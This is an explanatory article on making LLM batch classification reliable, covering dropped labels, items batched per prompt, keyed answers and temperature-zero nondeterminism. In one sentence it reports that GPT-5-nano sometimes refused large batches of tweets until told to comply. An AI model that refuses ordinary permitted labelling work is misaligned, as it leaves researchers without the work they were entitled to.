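The remaining links were mostly plausible. The researchers asked Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra to look for wrong links in a random sample of 1,445, and they rejected 1.5% and 2.3% respectively. This check did not cover links that the annotating model had failed to make. Such omissions still occur because one phrase can match several features, so the model has to write a short list for each phrase, and the loop does not ensure that the list is complete.

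In a comparison with 1,301 human answers, the model selected 63.3% of the features that people had selected. It matched the human answer exactly in 74.2% of the records where people chose one feature, 34.1% where they chose two or three, and 13.8% where they chose four or more. In an audit, the researchers found that many of the disagreements over longer lists were human mistakes, so the model probably missed less than these figures suggest. To guarantee an answer for every feature as well, a program would have to ask about each pair of phrase and feature, which would take a hundred times as many calls with 100 candidates per phrase.

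### Loops over small batches

When the categories don't exist yet, separate calls can also produce near-duplicate labels. The model doesn't see what it wrote before, so it may call one group "refund for damaged item" and a nearly identical one "damaged product refund". *RAILS* (Oliya, Sawczuk and Białobrzeski, 2026) describes a system that addresses this at Zendesk, which makes customer-support software.

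The system goes through support tickets in batches of 15. For each ticket, the program looks up the five existing labels with the most similar embeddings and adds them to the prompt. The model then gives every ticket one of these labels, a new label, or NOISE if the ticket has no meaningful content. If a new label is very similar to an existing one, code merges the two. The model reused an existing label for about 90% of tickets, and code merged about 78% of the new labels into old ones.

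In a test with 438,759 tickets, the system made about 29,250 calls, none of which failed. Oliya and colleagues estimate the model cost per 100,000 tickets at $1.08 with Amazon's Nova Lite and $59.16 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sending tickets in batches of 15 reduces the number of calls but weakens the guarantee that every ticket gets a label. The loop ensures that every ticket goes to the model, but a call can succeed technically and return only 14 labels, so the program still has to check that each batch comes back with 15.

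On six public datasets with 18 to 102 categories each, the labels' average accuracy was 59.3% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the four models tested. This measure matches each of the system's categories to at most one reference category, so some of the errors come from reasonable groups that are only broader or narrower than the reference categories.

Tickets can also be lost under the NOISE label. Oliya and colleagues observed that some non-English tickets were labelled NOISE, a risk they associate with weaker models. Such a ticket has a valid label and passes a coverage check, but it appears under no topic, so anyone who reads only the topics will miss it.

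### One prompt followed by a check

A single prompt gives the model all the items while it forms the groups, and code can check afterwards that none are missing. *OpenNovelty* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) organizes research papers this way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 receives the titles and abstracts of up to 50 papers and writes a complete taxonomy in one call. A program then checks that every paper appears exactly once and that every identifier belongs to a paper in the set.

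Code removes invented identifiers and extra copies. If papers are missing, the model gets one attempt to place them in existing categories. This restriction avoids the problem in the card-sorting study, where the model put a restored card in a new category of its own. If the taxonomy is still invalid, the program marks it for human review. Unlike the car researchers, Zhang and colleagues refuse to create an "Unassigned" category just to make the result pass. Their approach leaves some taxonomies unfinished but makes the problem visible. Removing extra copies can leave a paper in the less suitable of two categories, because the code looks only at identifiers.

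A complete taxonomy can still group papers poorly. In *TaxoBench*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) gave recent models the papers from 72 published surveys, about 53 per survey, and compared the models' taxonomies with the surveys' own. They used the adjusted Rand index, which measures how often two groupings agree on whether a pair of papers belongs together, adjusted so that identical groupings score 100% and random ones about 0%. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5, scored 34.92%.

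The benchmark also gives a rough upper limit on omissions. For eight configurations of slightly older models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the researchers could match between 3,371 and 3,757 of the 3,815 papers to the expert taxonomies, leaving 1.5% to 11.6% unmatched. Those unmatched papers include some from surveys that had no model taxonomy. Even 11.6% is far below the 40% in the car catalogues, though organizing papers was these models' main task rather than an intermediate step.

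The same papers can be organized in several sensible ways, so the low agreement doesn't mean that most of them were in the wrong place. On ten of the surveys, agreement between two people who built taxonomies independently was only 22.92%, while agreement between the models and the experts was 35.76%. The number and size of GPT-5.6's categories are harder to defend. It created 28 per survey on average, twice as many as the experts, and 43.5% of them contained a single paper. A taxonomy like that can pass all three of OpenNovelty's checks while leaving many papers ungrouped.

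## Many items in one prompt: tweets and political texts

When the categories already exist, a loop that sends one item per call can cover every item, but it repeats the instructions each time. In political science, these instructions often include a codebook, which defines each category and can be much longer than a tweet. Putting several items in one prompt lets them share one copy of the instructions. If the instructions take P tokens, each item takes t tokens and a prompt holds b items, the input per item is t + P/b tokens. Compared with sending one item per call, putting 25 items in a prompt cuts the instruction tokens per item by 96%, and putting in 100 cuts them by 99%, so going from 100 to 1,000 saves very little more.

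Time savings follow a similar pattern. In *Low-Latency Semantic Processing with Optimal Prompt-Level Batching*, Qu, Madden and Li (2026) timed five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that every call had a fixed delay, typically about a second. Putting eight items in each prompt achieved a median of 89% of the possible time saving. On short texts, accuracy stayed about the same from one item per prompt to 100. But each task had only 100 documents, so a drop of one or two percentage points would be hard to tell from chance.

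### Eight models and 3,962 tweets

Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, ran a much larger test on 3,962 tweets about content moderation that two trained research assistants had already coded. The models classified each tweet by whether it was relevant, whether it treated moderation as a problem or a solution, its stance on Section 230 (the US law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts), and which of six topics it covered. The researchers tried eight models and nine prompt sizes, from 1 to 1,000 tweets. Including a further experiment on asking several questions at once, they collected about 963,000 classifications.

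Six of the eight models lost less than 2 percentage points of accuracy when the number of tweets per prompt rose from one to 100, while token costs fell by over 80%. Claude Haiku 4.5 never lost more than 1.1 points, even at 1,000 tweets per prompt, where the Google and Alibaba models had lost 3 to 4 points. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano lost 27 to 36 points at the largest sizes, and the program couldn't parse many of their answers. GPT-5-nano's accuracy began to fall at five tweets per prompt, and the model sometimes refused large batches until the researchers added an instruction to comply.

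These two were also the only models that ran with reasoning, at low effort, and at a temperature of 1, because neither setting could be reduced to zero. The experiment can't separate the effects of those settings from the effects of the models themselves. Low effort is a plausible cause, since Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman found that GPT-5 got worse on longer lists at low effort but not at medium or high.

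The effect of prompt size also depended on the question. Most models lost 5 to 9 points on relevance by the time prompts reached 1,000 tweets, but several got better at identifying topics as the prompts grew. Pipal and colleagues suggest that seeing many tweets together helps a model separate one topic from another. That may be right, but only 611 tweets had a topic label, so each model's topic result at 1,000 per prompt comes from a single call. The researchers ran every condition once, with the tweets in one shuffled order.

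They recommend 25 to 100 items per prompt and note that the accuracy lost in this range is smaller than the disagreement between the human coders, who differed on 6% to 21% of tweets. This is a reasonable standard for the average error, but people mostly disagree about ambiguous tweets, and a broken answer also loses the labels for easy ones.

### Several questions at once

A researcher with four questions about each tweet can also ask them all in one prompt. For 100,000 tweets, asking one question about one tweet per call takes 400,000 calls, while putting 25 tweets and all four questions in each prompt takes 4,000. Pipal and colleagues estimate that this cuts the cost with a mid-priced model from about $337 to under $50.

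They tested 4, 10 and 25 questions per prompt, adding unscored questions about things like sarcasm. With 25 tweets per prompt, accuracy with up to ten questions stayed within 2.2 points of accuracy with one for every model except GPT-5-nano. Asking 25 questions lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 6.1 points for seven of the models and by 15.5 points for GPT-5-nano.

More questions also make the prompt longer, from about 2,300 tokens of instructions for four questions to 5,700 for 25. To test whether the length itself caused the loss, the researchers padded a four-question prompt to 5,700 tokens with background text on the history of content moderation. All the models did about as well on it as on the short four-question prompt, so the loss came from the extra questions rather than the extra length.

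### Small average changes and very large failures

Hilbig (2026), in *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs*, covered a much wider range of material, with 34 political classification tasks that included protest reports, party manifestos and survey answers. Five of the nine models were open and ran on a laptop, and the other four were commercial. Hilbig counted an output as unusable if a program couldn't parse it, it had the wrong shape, or it contained a label outside the allowed set. With one item per call, 95 of 147,825 outputs (0.064%) were unusable.

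The five open models then labelled ten items per prompt. Their average F1 scores, which measure accuracy from 0 to 1, hardly changed, moving by between −0.023 and +0.010 depending on the model. But Gemma 4 26B produced unusable output for 72% of the items when sorting Mexican access-to-information requests by topic, and Qwen3-30B-A3B did so for 51% of the items in a task about types of protest in the United States. In a separate test of two OpenAI models on ten tasks, gpt-5.5 failed on 68% of the protest items.

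The table counts the combinations of model and task in which at least 5% of the output was unusable.

| Models | Items per prompt | Combinations tested | At least 5% unusable | Worst rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open models | 10 | 170 | 7 | 72% |
| gpt-5.5 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 68% |
| gpt-5.5 | 20 | 10 | 6 | 48% |
| gpt-5.4-nano | 10 | 10 | 2 | 12% |
| gpt-5.4-nano | 20 | 10 | 2 | 8% |

Six of the seven bad combinations among the open models involved Qwen3-30B-A3B. The more expensive gpt-5.5 failed much more often than gpt-5.4-nano. Adding items to a prompt did not always increase the failure rate. On the protest task, gpt-5.5 failed on 68% of items with ten per prompt and 40% with twenty.

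Averages hide such failures because each task counts for only 1/34 of a model's score. The best F1 any model achieved on the information requests, with one item per call, was 0.502, so even a fall from there to zero would lower a 34-task average by only 0.015. The seven bad combinations add only about 1.2 percentage points to the failure rate averaged over all 170 combinations. A researcher sorting those information requests with Gemma would still lose almost three quarters of the labels.

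Hilbig doesn't trace the causes. One syntax error can make all ten labels in an answer unreadable, and losing 72% of 500 requests is equivalent to losing 36 of the 50 prompts entirely. Some answers may also have been cut off, because the open models could write at most 1,024 tokens and an answer for ten requests had 70 values, a yes or no for each of seven topics per request. Long codebooks also seem to be a risk. Only 13 of the 34 tasks had one, but those tasks account for six of the seven bad combinations among the open models.

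Pipal and colleagues used short tweets and short codebooks. Two of Hilbig's tasks, on relevance and stance, used tweets from the same collection, and every open model produced less than 5% unusable output on both. So the two studies agree where they overlap, but the tweet results are a poor guide to tasks with many categories and long instructions.

### Scores that leave out the failures

F1 combines two rates. Precision is the share of items placed in a category that really belong there, and recall is the share of items belonging there that the model found. Then

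F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose 40 of 100 posts are about protests, and a model's output is unusable for half of the posts. The usable half contains 20 protest posts. The model finds 18 of them and wrongly labels two others as protest posts, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.9. Over all 100 posts, it found only 18 of the 40 protest posts, so recall falls to 0.45 and F1 to 0.6.

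Hilbig calculated the main scores over usable outputs only and warns readers to check the failure rates too. Excluding unusable outputs makes no difference when they are 0.064% of the total, but when they are 72%, the score describes only the remaining 28% of items, which may not be typical. If models break the format more often on long or complicated texts, the remaining texts are easier, and a model's F1 can rise because its failures on the hard ones are excluded. Hilbig also calculated the scores with unusable outputs counted as failures, and the largest average loss grew only from 0.023 to 0.025, again because the average covers 34 tasks.

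In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), Mistral 7B was asked to assign 38,377 documents to sixteen categories and gave no readable category for 2,771 of them. Leaving those documents out raised its accuracy by about three points. Doing the same for gpt-oss-20b, which had nine such documents, did not matter.

### One dropped label in a list of 25

Unusable output is easy to notice, but a list of labels can be readable and still be wrong because one label is missing. Pipal and colleagues asked for a plain list of labels in the order of the tweets, so only a label's position showed which tweet it belonged to.

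Suppose a prompt contains 25 tweets, and the model skips tweet 7 but labels the rest correctly. The program then gives tweet 7 the seventh label in the list, which the model wrote for tweet 8. Every later label also moves up by one tweet.

| Tweet | Correct label | Label the program stores | Written for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | relevant | relevant | tweet 5 |
| 6 | irrelevant | irrelevant | tweet 6 |
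| 7 | relevant | irrelevant | tweet 8 |
| 8 | irrelevant | irrelevant | tweet 9 |
| 9 | irrelevant | relevant | tweet 10 |
| ... | ... | ... | ... |
| 24 | relevant | irrelevant | tweet 25 |
| 25 | irrelevant | none | – |

Tweets 7 to 24 now each have the next tweet's label, and tweet 25 has none. Some of these 18 labels, such as tweet 8's, are still correct by chance. In the data used by Pipal and colleagues, 59% of tweets were relevant, so the probability that two random tweets have the same label is 0.59² + 0.41², or 52%. About nine of the 18 labels would therefore be wrong. If the labels were six equally common topics, about 15 would be wrong. Including tweet 25, one dropped label leaves 10 to 16 of the 25 tweets with a wrong label or none, even though the model misclassified none of them. A label dropped at a random place affects about half the list on average, which is 13 tweets in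 a list of 25 and about 500 in a list of 1,000.

Counting the labels exposes this error, since there are only 24. But the count doesn't show where the gap is, so the whole list has to be redone. If the model also writes the label for tweet 18 twice, the list has 25 labels again and meets every formal requirement. Tweets 7 to 17 then each have the next tweet's label, so up to eleven labels are wrong, while those from tweet 18 on are correct.

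Six of the models in the tweet experiment must have kept their labels matched to the right tweets nearly all the time. At 1,000 tweets per prompt, each model answered all four questions in only eight calls, so labels that shifted early in one call would have lowered accuracy a lot. Shifted labels may have contributed to the collapse of GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, but it's impossible to tell a shift from bad judgement using the accuracy figures.

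### Numbered items and keyed answers

The solution is to number the items in the prompt and have the model repeat the number with each label. In JSON, the answer contains pairs such as "6": "irrelevant" and "8": "irrelevant". If the model skips tweet 7, the label for tweet 8 stays with tweet 8, and the program can detect that tweet 7 is missing and send it again.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *OverPrompt*, used this format with an early version of ChatGPT. They had found that ordinary code could fix most untidy answers but not one with the wrong number of labels. An example in their paper shows that a key ties a label to an item's number but doesn't prove that the model judged the right text. Ten film-review sentences were numbered from 0 to 9, but the sample answer in the prompt started at 1. Baidu's Ernie Bot returned labels for 1 to 9 and omitted sentence 0. The gap was obvious,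 and the model gave all ten labels once the sample started at 0. Its first answer had also labelled a clearly favourable sentence negative, which it corrected in the second.

The numbers have to be in the input as well. *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a model has no direct access to the position numbers of its tokens and can't count reliably, so writing explicit numbers into the text helps. *BatchPrompt* (Lin, Diesendruck and colleagues, 2024) warns that without numbered inputs a model might return 15 answers for 16 items. In *Processing multiple text excerpts with Gemini API*, a developer, billziss, describes sending 100 short texts to Gemini 2.0 Flash and getting sometimes fewer and sometimes more than 100 results, until each text had its own ID. These are anecdotes about old models, but they fit the explanation in *Strategies for Span Labeling*.

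*Double-Edged Sword or Sharp Tool?* describes a complete version of the method, in which each prompt holds 30 sentences from pupils' writing and each row of the answer starts with a sentence's identifier. A program checks the number of rows, compares the identifiers with the input row by row, and rejects labels that aren't on the list. If any check fails, it reruns the whole batch. A schema can also require a key for every item.

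Keys also help with the layout problem from the shop example, where the model listed message numbers under billing, delivery and returns. In *Exploring the Zero-Shot Capabilities of LLMs Handling Multiple Problems at once*, Wang, Kodner and Rambow (2024) compared this layout with one where the model writes a label for each text. They tested seven models, including GPT-4, with up to 100 texts per prompt. When the models labeled each text, average accuracy was 72.3%, compared with 75.5% for one text per call. When they listed the text numbers under each category, accuracy was 12.1 points lower than with a label for each text. With a separate prompt for each category, it was 32 points lower, because the models almost always put some texts in several categories and left others out more often.

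The researchers then replaced every text with its correct label, so the models only had to collect the numbers. The strongest models did this almost perfectly. They could classify texts and list numbers separately, but they did badly when they had to do both at once. The models are old and the gap may have narrowed, but this is direct evidence for arranging answers by item.

### The number of items and the length of the prompt

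Longer batches contain both more items and more text. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) tried to separate the effects of the two in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*. They gave sixteen models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, between 2 and 2,000 items and asked for an exact total, such as the number of positive film reviews. They used only items that all the models had classified correctly one at a time. The success rate declined slowly at first, dropped noticeably above 200 items and was below 20% for every model at 2,000.

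An exact total is a far stricter test than the one used for the tweets, which helps explain why this result looks much worse. A model could easily fail this test and still label nearly every item correctly. If it labels each item correctly with a probability of 99.9%, it has an 82% chance of making no mistakes in 200 items, 37% in 1,000 and 14% in 2,000. Its chances of getting the total right are a little higher, because some mistakes cancel out.

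In a second version, twelve of the cheaper and open models had to write a label for every item before giving the total. Failed runs averaged 5.5 wrong labels for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 117 for Grok 4 Fast. Labels were missing in 171 of 4,620 runs (3.7%), almost always with 500 items or more. Only 27 of these answers included a suggestion to split the job into batches.

To test the effect of length, Chen and colleagues added irrelevant sentences to each item, which raised the average prompt length per item from 136 to 326 tokens. This made almost no difference to success when the number of items was the same. Across all runs, success had a rank correlation of −0.61 with the number of items and −0.37 with prompt length. Extra text also did no harm in the control prompt of Pipal and colleagues. In both experiments, though, the models could safely ignore the extra text, and long documents that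 have to be read closely may be harder to process in bulk. Still, limiting the number of items per prompt makes more sense than limiting tokens alone.

The right limit on items per prompt can be very low for a small model. In *Scalable LLM-based Coding of Dialogue in Healthcare Simulation*, Garces, Fernandez-Nieto and colleagues (2026) used a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 to code 4,057 remarks by nursing students in training exercises. They wanted the results in time for the discussion after each session, but coding one remark per prompt took at least 13 minutes per session. Coding twenty per prompt took about two minutes. F1 was 0.60 to 0.63 with one remark per prompt and 0.51 to 0.61 with twenty, depending on how much guidance and context the prompt gave. With 70 remarks, it was only 0.19 to 0.39.

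In one of the two prompts that fell to 0.19, recall dropped from 0.59 to 0.12, while precision dropped only from 0.67 to 0.51. The model mostly failed to assign codes, and less often assigned wrong ones. Skipping remarks would produce this pattern, but so would returning a row of zeros for every remark. Either way, 70 items is well within the range that was safe for most of the commercial models labelling tweets.

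### Position in the list and voting over shuffled orders

An item's place in the prompt can also affect its label, because the model writes each label after seeing the ones before it. Lin and colleagues moved items through every position in prompts of 16 and 32 items and found that the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 varied with position. For example, when asked whether the Song of Songs is in the Old Testament, the model answered yes if the question was in position 1, 6 or 12 and no if it was in position 4 or 8.

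To solve this, they shuffled the items, ran the prompt several times and took the most frequent answer for each item. The Song of Songs gets three votes for yes and two for no, so the final answer is yes. Since the order changes every time, the program has to keep track of which item is which. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on 320 such yes-or-no questions, which was 90.6% with one question per prompt.

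| Rounds of voting | 32 questions per prompt | 64 questions per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.8% | 72.8% |
| 3 | 89.7% | 76.8% |
| 5 | 90.6% | 82.8% |
| 9 | 90.9% | 86.3% |

Voting works only if the model is usually right and its mistakes differ between rounds. If every answer had an independent 72.8% chance of being right with 64 questions per prompt, voting over five rounds would give 87% accuracy, but the actual accuracy was 82.8%. Some questions evidently got the same wrong answer wherever they appeared in the prompt. For GPT-3.5, voting over nine rounds with 32 questions per prompt raised accuracy from 70.0% to 77.8%, still below the 86.8% it reached with one question per prompt.

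Each round also sends all the items again. To reduce the number of input tokens, Lin and colleagues had the model mark the answers it was confident about and dropped a question after two identical confident answers in a row. With 32 questions per prompt and up to five rounds, GPT-4 matched its single-question accuracy using a little over a quarter of the input tokens.

Other early experiments found that an item's position in the prompt had little effect. Li and colleagues tried 100 random orders of ten items and got the same accuracy every time, and Wang and colleagues saw no clear pattern across positions in prompts of up to 100 texts. Reshuffling the items also made little difference in the experiment with exact totals.

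Random shuffles may miss the problem, however, because they spread every category evenly through the prompt. In *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026), Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados arranged the items deliberately. They asked fifteen models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which of two labels was more common among 2,000 items, split 1,100 to 900. The models usually did best when the majority came first and often did worst when it was in the middle. Accuracy differed between the best and worst arrangements by at least 40 points for every model and by about 90 for some. The effect still appeared with 100 items, and telling the models to process every item didn't reliably help.

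The models' written reasoning suggests that this happened because they judged the whole list from a sample. Chen and colleagues read 222 reasoning texts that had led to wrong answers. In 72% of them, the model mainly discussed items from the start of the list, usually stopping within the first 200. If a prompt requires a label for each numbered item, this shortcut would leave labels missing, so the size of the effect doesn't carry over to such prompts. But real data often arrive sorted by date, source or customer, with similar items next to each other, and a program can easily shuffle them before dividing them into prompts, as long as each item keeps its identifier.

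## The same prompt sent ten times at temperature zero

When a prompt contains only one item, neither the other items nor their order can affect its label. A second run can still return a different label, even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely token.

### Five models, eight tasks, ten runs

Atıl, Aykent and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, measured how often models give different answers to the same prompt. They tested five models running on providers' servers: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3, and Mixtral-8x7B. All five are old, so the rates are weak evidence about current models. The tasks were eight sets of 100 to 282 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as accounting, European history and whether a list of directions leads back to its starting point. Answering a multiple-choice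 question is much like sorting a single item, since the model has to choose one option from a list. They set the temperature to zero and sent every question ten times, both with and without worked examples in the prompt.

No model gave the same outputs or the same accuracy on every run across all the tasks. On some tasks, a model's best run scored up to 15 percentage points higher than its worst.

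To measure stability question by question, the researchers defined a total agreement rate over N runs:

TAR@N = questions with the same output in all N runs ÷ all questions

The rate has two versions. TARr compares the raw text character by character, and TARa compares only the answer that a program extracts from it. "The answer is a)" and "a) is the answer" therefore count as a match under TARa but not under TARr. The table shows some results for prompts with worked examples, from the preprint *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atıl, Aykent and colleagues, 2024).

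| Model and task | Median accuracy | TARa@10 | TARr@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, directions | 98.8% | 99.6% | 46.0% |
| GPT-4o, accounting | 74.5% | 66.7% | 4.6% |
| GPT-4o, college mathematics | 69.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5, college mathematics | 38.0% | 89.0% | 76.0% |
| Mixtral, college mathematics | 31.5% | 7.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-4o didn't write the same text all ten times for any of the mathematics questions, but it gave the same answer all ten times to half of them. For sorting, agreement on the answer (TARa) matters more than agreement on the text, as long as the program can read every variant of the answer. Atıl and colleagues extracted the answers with a program that had many hard-coded rules, so it may have misread some changes of format as changes of answer.

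A total agreement rate (TAR) over ten runs looks worse than a flip rate between two runs, because every extra run is another chance for the answer to change. Suppose a model has a 98% chance of giving each item its usual label, independently in each run. All the labels for an item would then match 96% of the time over two runs, 90% over five and 82% over ten. Rates from different studies are comparable only if the number of runs is the same.

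### What the 70-point gap measures

The paper also reports a gap of up to 70 points between best and worst possible accuracy. Best possible accuracy counts a question as correct if the model got it right in at least one run, and worst possible accuracy counts it only if the model got it right in every run, so the gap is not the difference between two individual runs.

Suppose a model labels four customer messages three times, and all four are really about billing.

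| Message | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | billing | billing | billing |
| 2 | billing | delivery | delivery |
| 3 | delivery | billing | returns |
| 4 | returns | returns | billing |

Each run gets two of the four messages right, so accuracy is 50% every time. But the model labels every message correctly in at least one run, so the best possible accuracy is 100%. Only message 1 is labeled correctly in every run, so the worst possible accuracy is 25%, and the gap is 75 points.

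The largest gap in the experiment was Mixtral's on college mathematics, where the best possible accuracy was 75% and the worst 3%. Its median accuracy of 31.5% was close to guessing, since each question had four options. Random guessing would score about 25% in each run, but over ten runs it would get 94% of the questions right at least once and almost none right every time. The gap therefore shows how many items switch between right and wrong across runs, but it is a poor guide to how much the overall score will change.

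A total can therefore stay stable while individual labels change. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), GPT-5 wrote test cases for 43 software requirements in three runs. Close to 96% of the test cases were valid each time, but for ten of the requirements the number of valid ones changed between runs. This variation may not matter to a company that only wants to know what share of its messages concern billing, but it will matter to a customer whose message goes to the wrong department.

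### How other people's requests can change a label

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traces the variation to rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of significant digits, so they round after each addition, and the order of the additions affects the result. With three significant digits, adding 1000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1000, because 1004 rounds back to 1000 after each addition. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 is 1008, which rounds to 1010.

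The order of addition depends on how busy the server is. Providers save time by processing requests from many users together in a server batch, which is different from putting many items in one prompt. The chips that run the models have many cores working in parallel. A large batch has enough separate sums to keep every core busy, so each core can compute whole sums from start to finish. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split a long sum into pieces, give them to different cores and add up the subtotals. The same numbers are then added in a different order, which may change the last digits of the result.

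Such tiny differences matter only when the two highest-scoring tokens are almost tied. Suppose a customer writes about being charged twice for a lost parcel, and the model's scores are 12.41 for "billing" and 12.40 for "delivery". At a temperature of 1, the model would choose between these two almost evenly, 50.2% to 49.8%. At zero, it picks "billing" unless a different order of addition raises the score for "delivery" by 0.02, in which case it picks "delivery". If the message were plainly about billing, the gap between the scores would be far too large for rounding to reverse. Labels should therefore change mostly on ambiguous items.

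Longer answers also give near-ties more chances to occur, and once one token differs, the model generates the rest from different preceding text. If each token had a 0.1% chance of coming out differently, a one-token label would change in 0.1% of runs and a 200-token explanation in 18%. Some of the changed explanations lead to a different label. Atıl and colleagues found that agreement fell as outputs got longer, for parsed answers as well as raw text.

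Thinking Machines Lab reports that the operations a model needs to generate text almost never depend on which parallel core finishes first, although the cores' unpredictable finishing order is a common alternative explanation for varying answers. When the lab multiplied the same two matrices a thousand times on one chip, the results were identical to the last bit. A server would return the same answers if it received exactly the same set of requests again, but each user controls only one of those requests.

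Atıl and colleagues had already suspected that the providers' optimizations caused the outputs to vary. When they ran the smaller Llama 3 model on their own hardware without such optimizations, its output was the same every time.

### A thousand descriptions of Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, a thousand times at temperature zero. The model wrote 80 different texts of 1,000 tokens, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they split, and the model wrote that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" in 992 of them and "New York City" in the other eight.

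All thousand answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. A sorting prompt that asks only for a label needs just a few tokens of output, so its results should be much more stable than those of a prompt that asks for an explanation first. If the item is ambiguous, though, the top candidates for the first token can still have nearly equal probabilities.

The company rewrote the operations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch, a property called batch invariance. For example, standard software might divide a sum over 1,000 earlier tokens into four pieces of 250 because four cores are free. The new version uses pieces of 256 and puts the remaining 232 tokens in a last piece, regardless of how many cores are free. With these changes, all thousand texts about Feynman were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, generating a thousand short answers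 took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

### Deterministic runs in late 2026

Anyone who runs an open model on their own server can now do something similar, because vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving models, both have a deterministic mode. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* still describes its mode as beta but lists dozens of tested models, including gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1. The mode also makes runs repeatable at temperatures above zero if the user fixes the seed, the number that determines the random choices. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* also lists support for temperatures above zero. In LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), SGLang's normal mode produced as many as 18 different outputs in 50 trials of one test,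 while the deterministic mode produced only one output in every test.

The main drawback is speed. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran two open models on four chips and found that SGLang's deterministic mode took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long per token as its standard mode, depending on the model and the load. For vLLM, it took 2.8 to 10.3 times as long. Much of this slowdown is avoidable, because the existing modes restrict each operation to one batch-invariant method when many faster methods are batch-invariant too. The problem is that the software switches between methods according to the batch, so Xin and colleagues fixed the choice in advance, which reduced the time to between 1.04 and 1.17 times the standard. *BlockLock* (2026) instead keeps the batch the same shape, which added 5.4% to 6.9% to the standard time in tests with two small models.

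Xin and colleagues also tested a standard SGLang server without such a mode. Changing only the load changed its answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems (2.5%). The models write out their working for these problems, so a short label should change less often.

Commercial providers promise less. OpenAI has offered a seed setting, along with a "fingerprint" that changes when the company changes its servers' configuration. According to OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter*, outputs will mostly be identical when both match, but this is not guaranteed. A user on its forum points out in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* that OpenAI has marked the setting as deprecated in one interface and left it out of another. Microsoft's *Reproducible output* warns that some variation is "not uncommon" even with the same seed and fingerprint. Cohere goes further and states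 that the same seed will produce the same tokens in consecutive requests, though updates to the model may change them later. However, a seed only fixes random choices, and there are none at temperature zero, so it has no effect on rounding.

Users can't set the temperature to zero on many newer models. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, lists the temperature setting as removed from Claude Opus 4.7. Its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says the same and adds that OpenRouter ignores the setting if a program sends it. A researcher could therefore ask for temperature zero, see no error message and report a setting that had no effect. In GPT-5.2, users can set the temperature if they switch reasoning off. According to OpenAI's *Model guidance*, they can't switch reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Sol.

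Repeating a job months later adds further causes of variation. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) names unannounced model updates and changes to the provider's software. Its experiments ran the methods under comparison on the same day and used a frozen version of the model where the provider offered one. For many sorting jobs, a simpler solution is to save each label the first time and reuse it. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) notes that a process can behave predictably even if some of the model calls inside it aren't repeatable. Saved labels prevent a record from changing category just because a program ran twice, but they don't help anyone who wants to reproduce the work from scratch.

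### Two studies that found stable labels

Other researchers have found much more stable labels at temperature zero. In *Reliable Decision Support with LLMs*, Megahed, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 14 models read 1,350 financial news articles five times each and judge whether the news was positive or negative for the company's shares. Most models gave the same label in all five runs for 88% to 98% of the articles (90% to 98% in the abstract), leaving 27 to 162 articles per model without five matching valid labels. The exceptions were two small versions of DeepSeek-R1, at 76.2% and 86%.

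von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Ain't Nothing But a Survey?*, used a harder set of categories. Three models sorted 5,072 answers from a German survey, in which people had explained why they took part, into 22 categories. Each prompt contained one answer, and the researchers ran everything twice. Agreement between the rounds was 0.99 for GPT-4o and 0.94 to 0.95 for Llama 3.2, while Mistral NeMo's labels were identical. The measure was an intraclass correlation, which is meant for numerical ratings. These categories have no numerical order, so 0.99 doesn't mean that 99% of answers kept their label.

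The number of runs explains a little of the difference from the results of Atıl and colleagues, who used ten runs rather than five. If Mixtral had the same chance of giving its usual answer on every mathematics question, its 7% agreement over ten runs would correspond to about 26% over five, still far below the 88% to 98% for the financial news.

The difficulty of the items probably explains more. Mixtral was close to guessing on college mathematics, which suggests many near-ties between answers. Megahed and colleagues, by contrast, used only articles that a news service had already tagged as positive or negative, which excluded neutral ones. In the first experiment, models were also stable on questions that were easy for them, as GPT-4o was on directions. The number of categories seems to matter less, since results were stable with 22.

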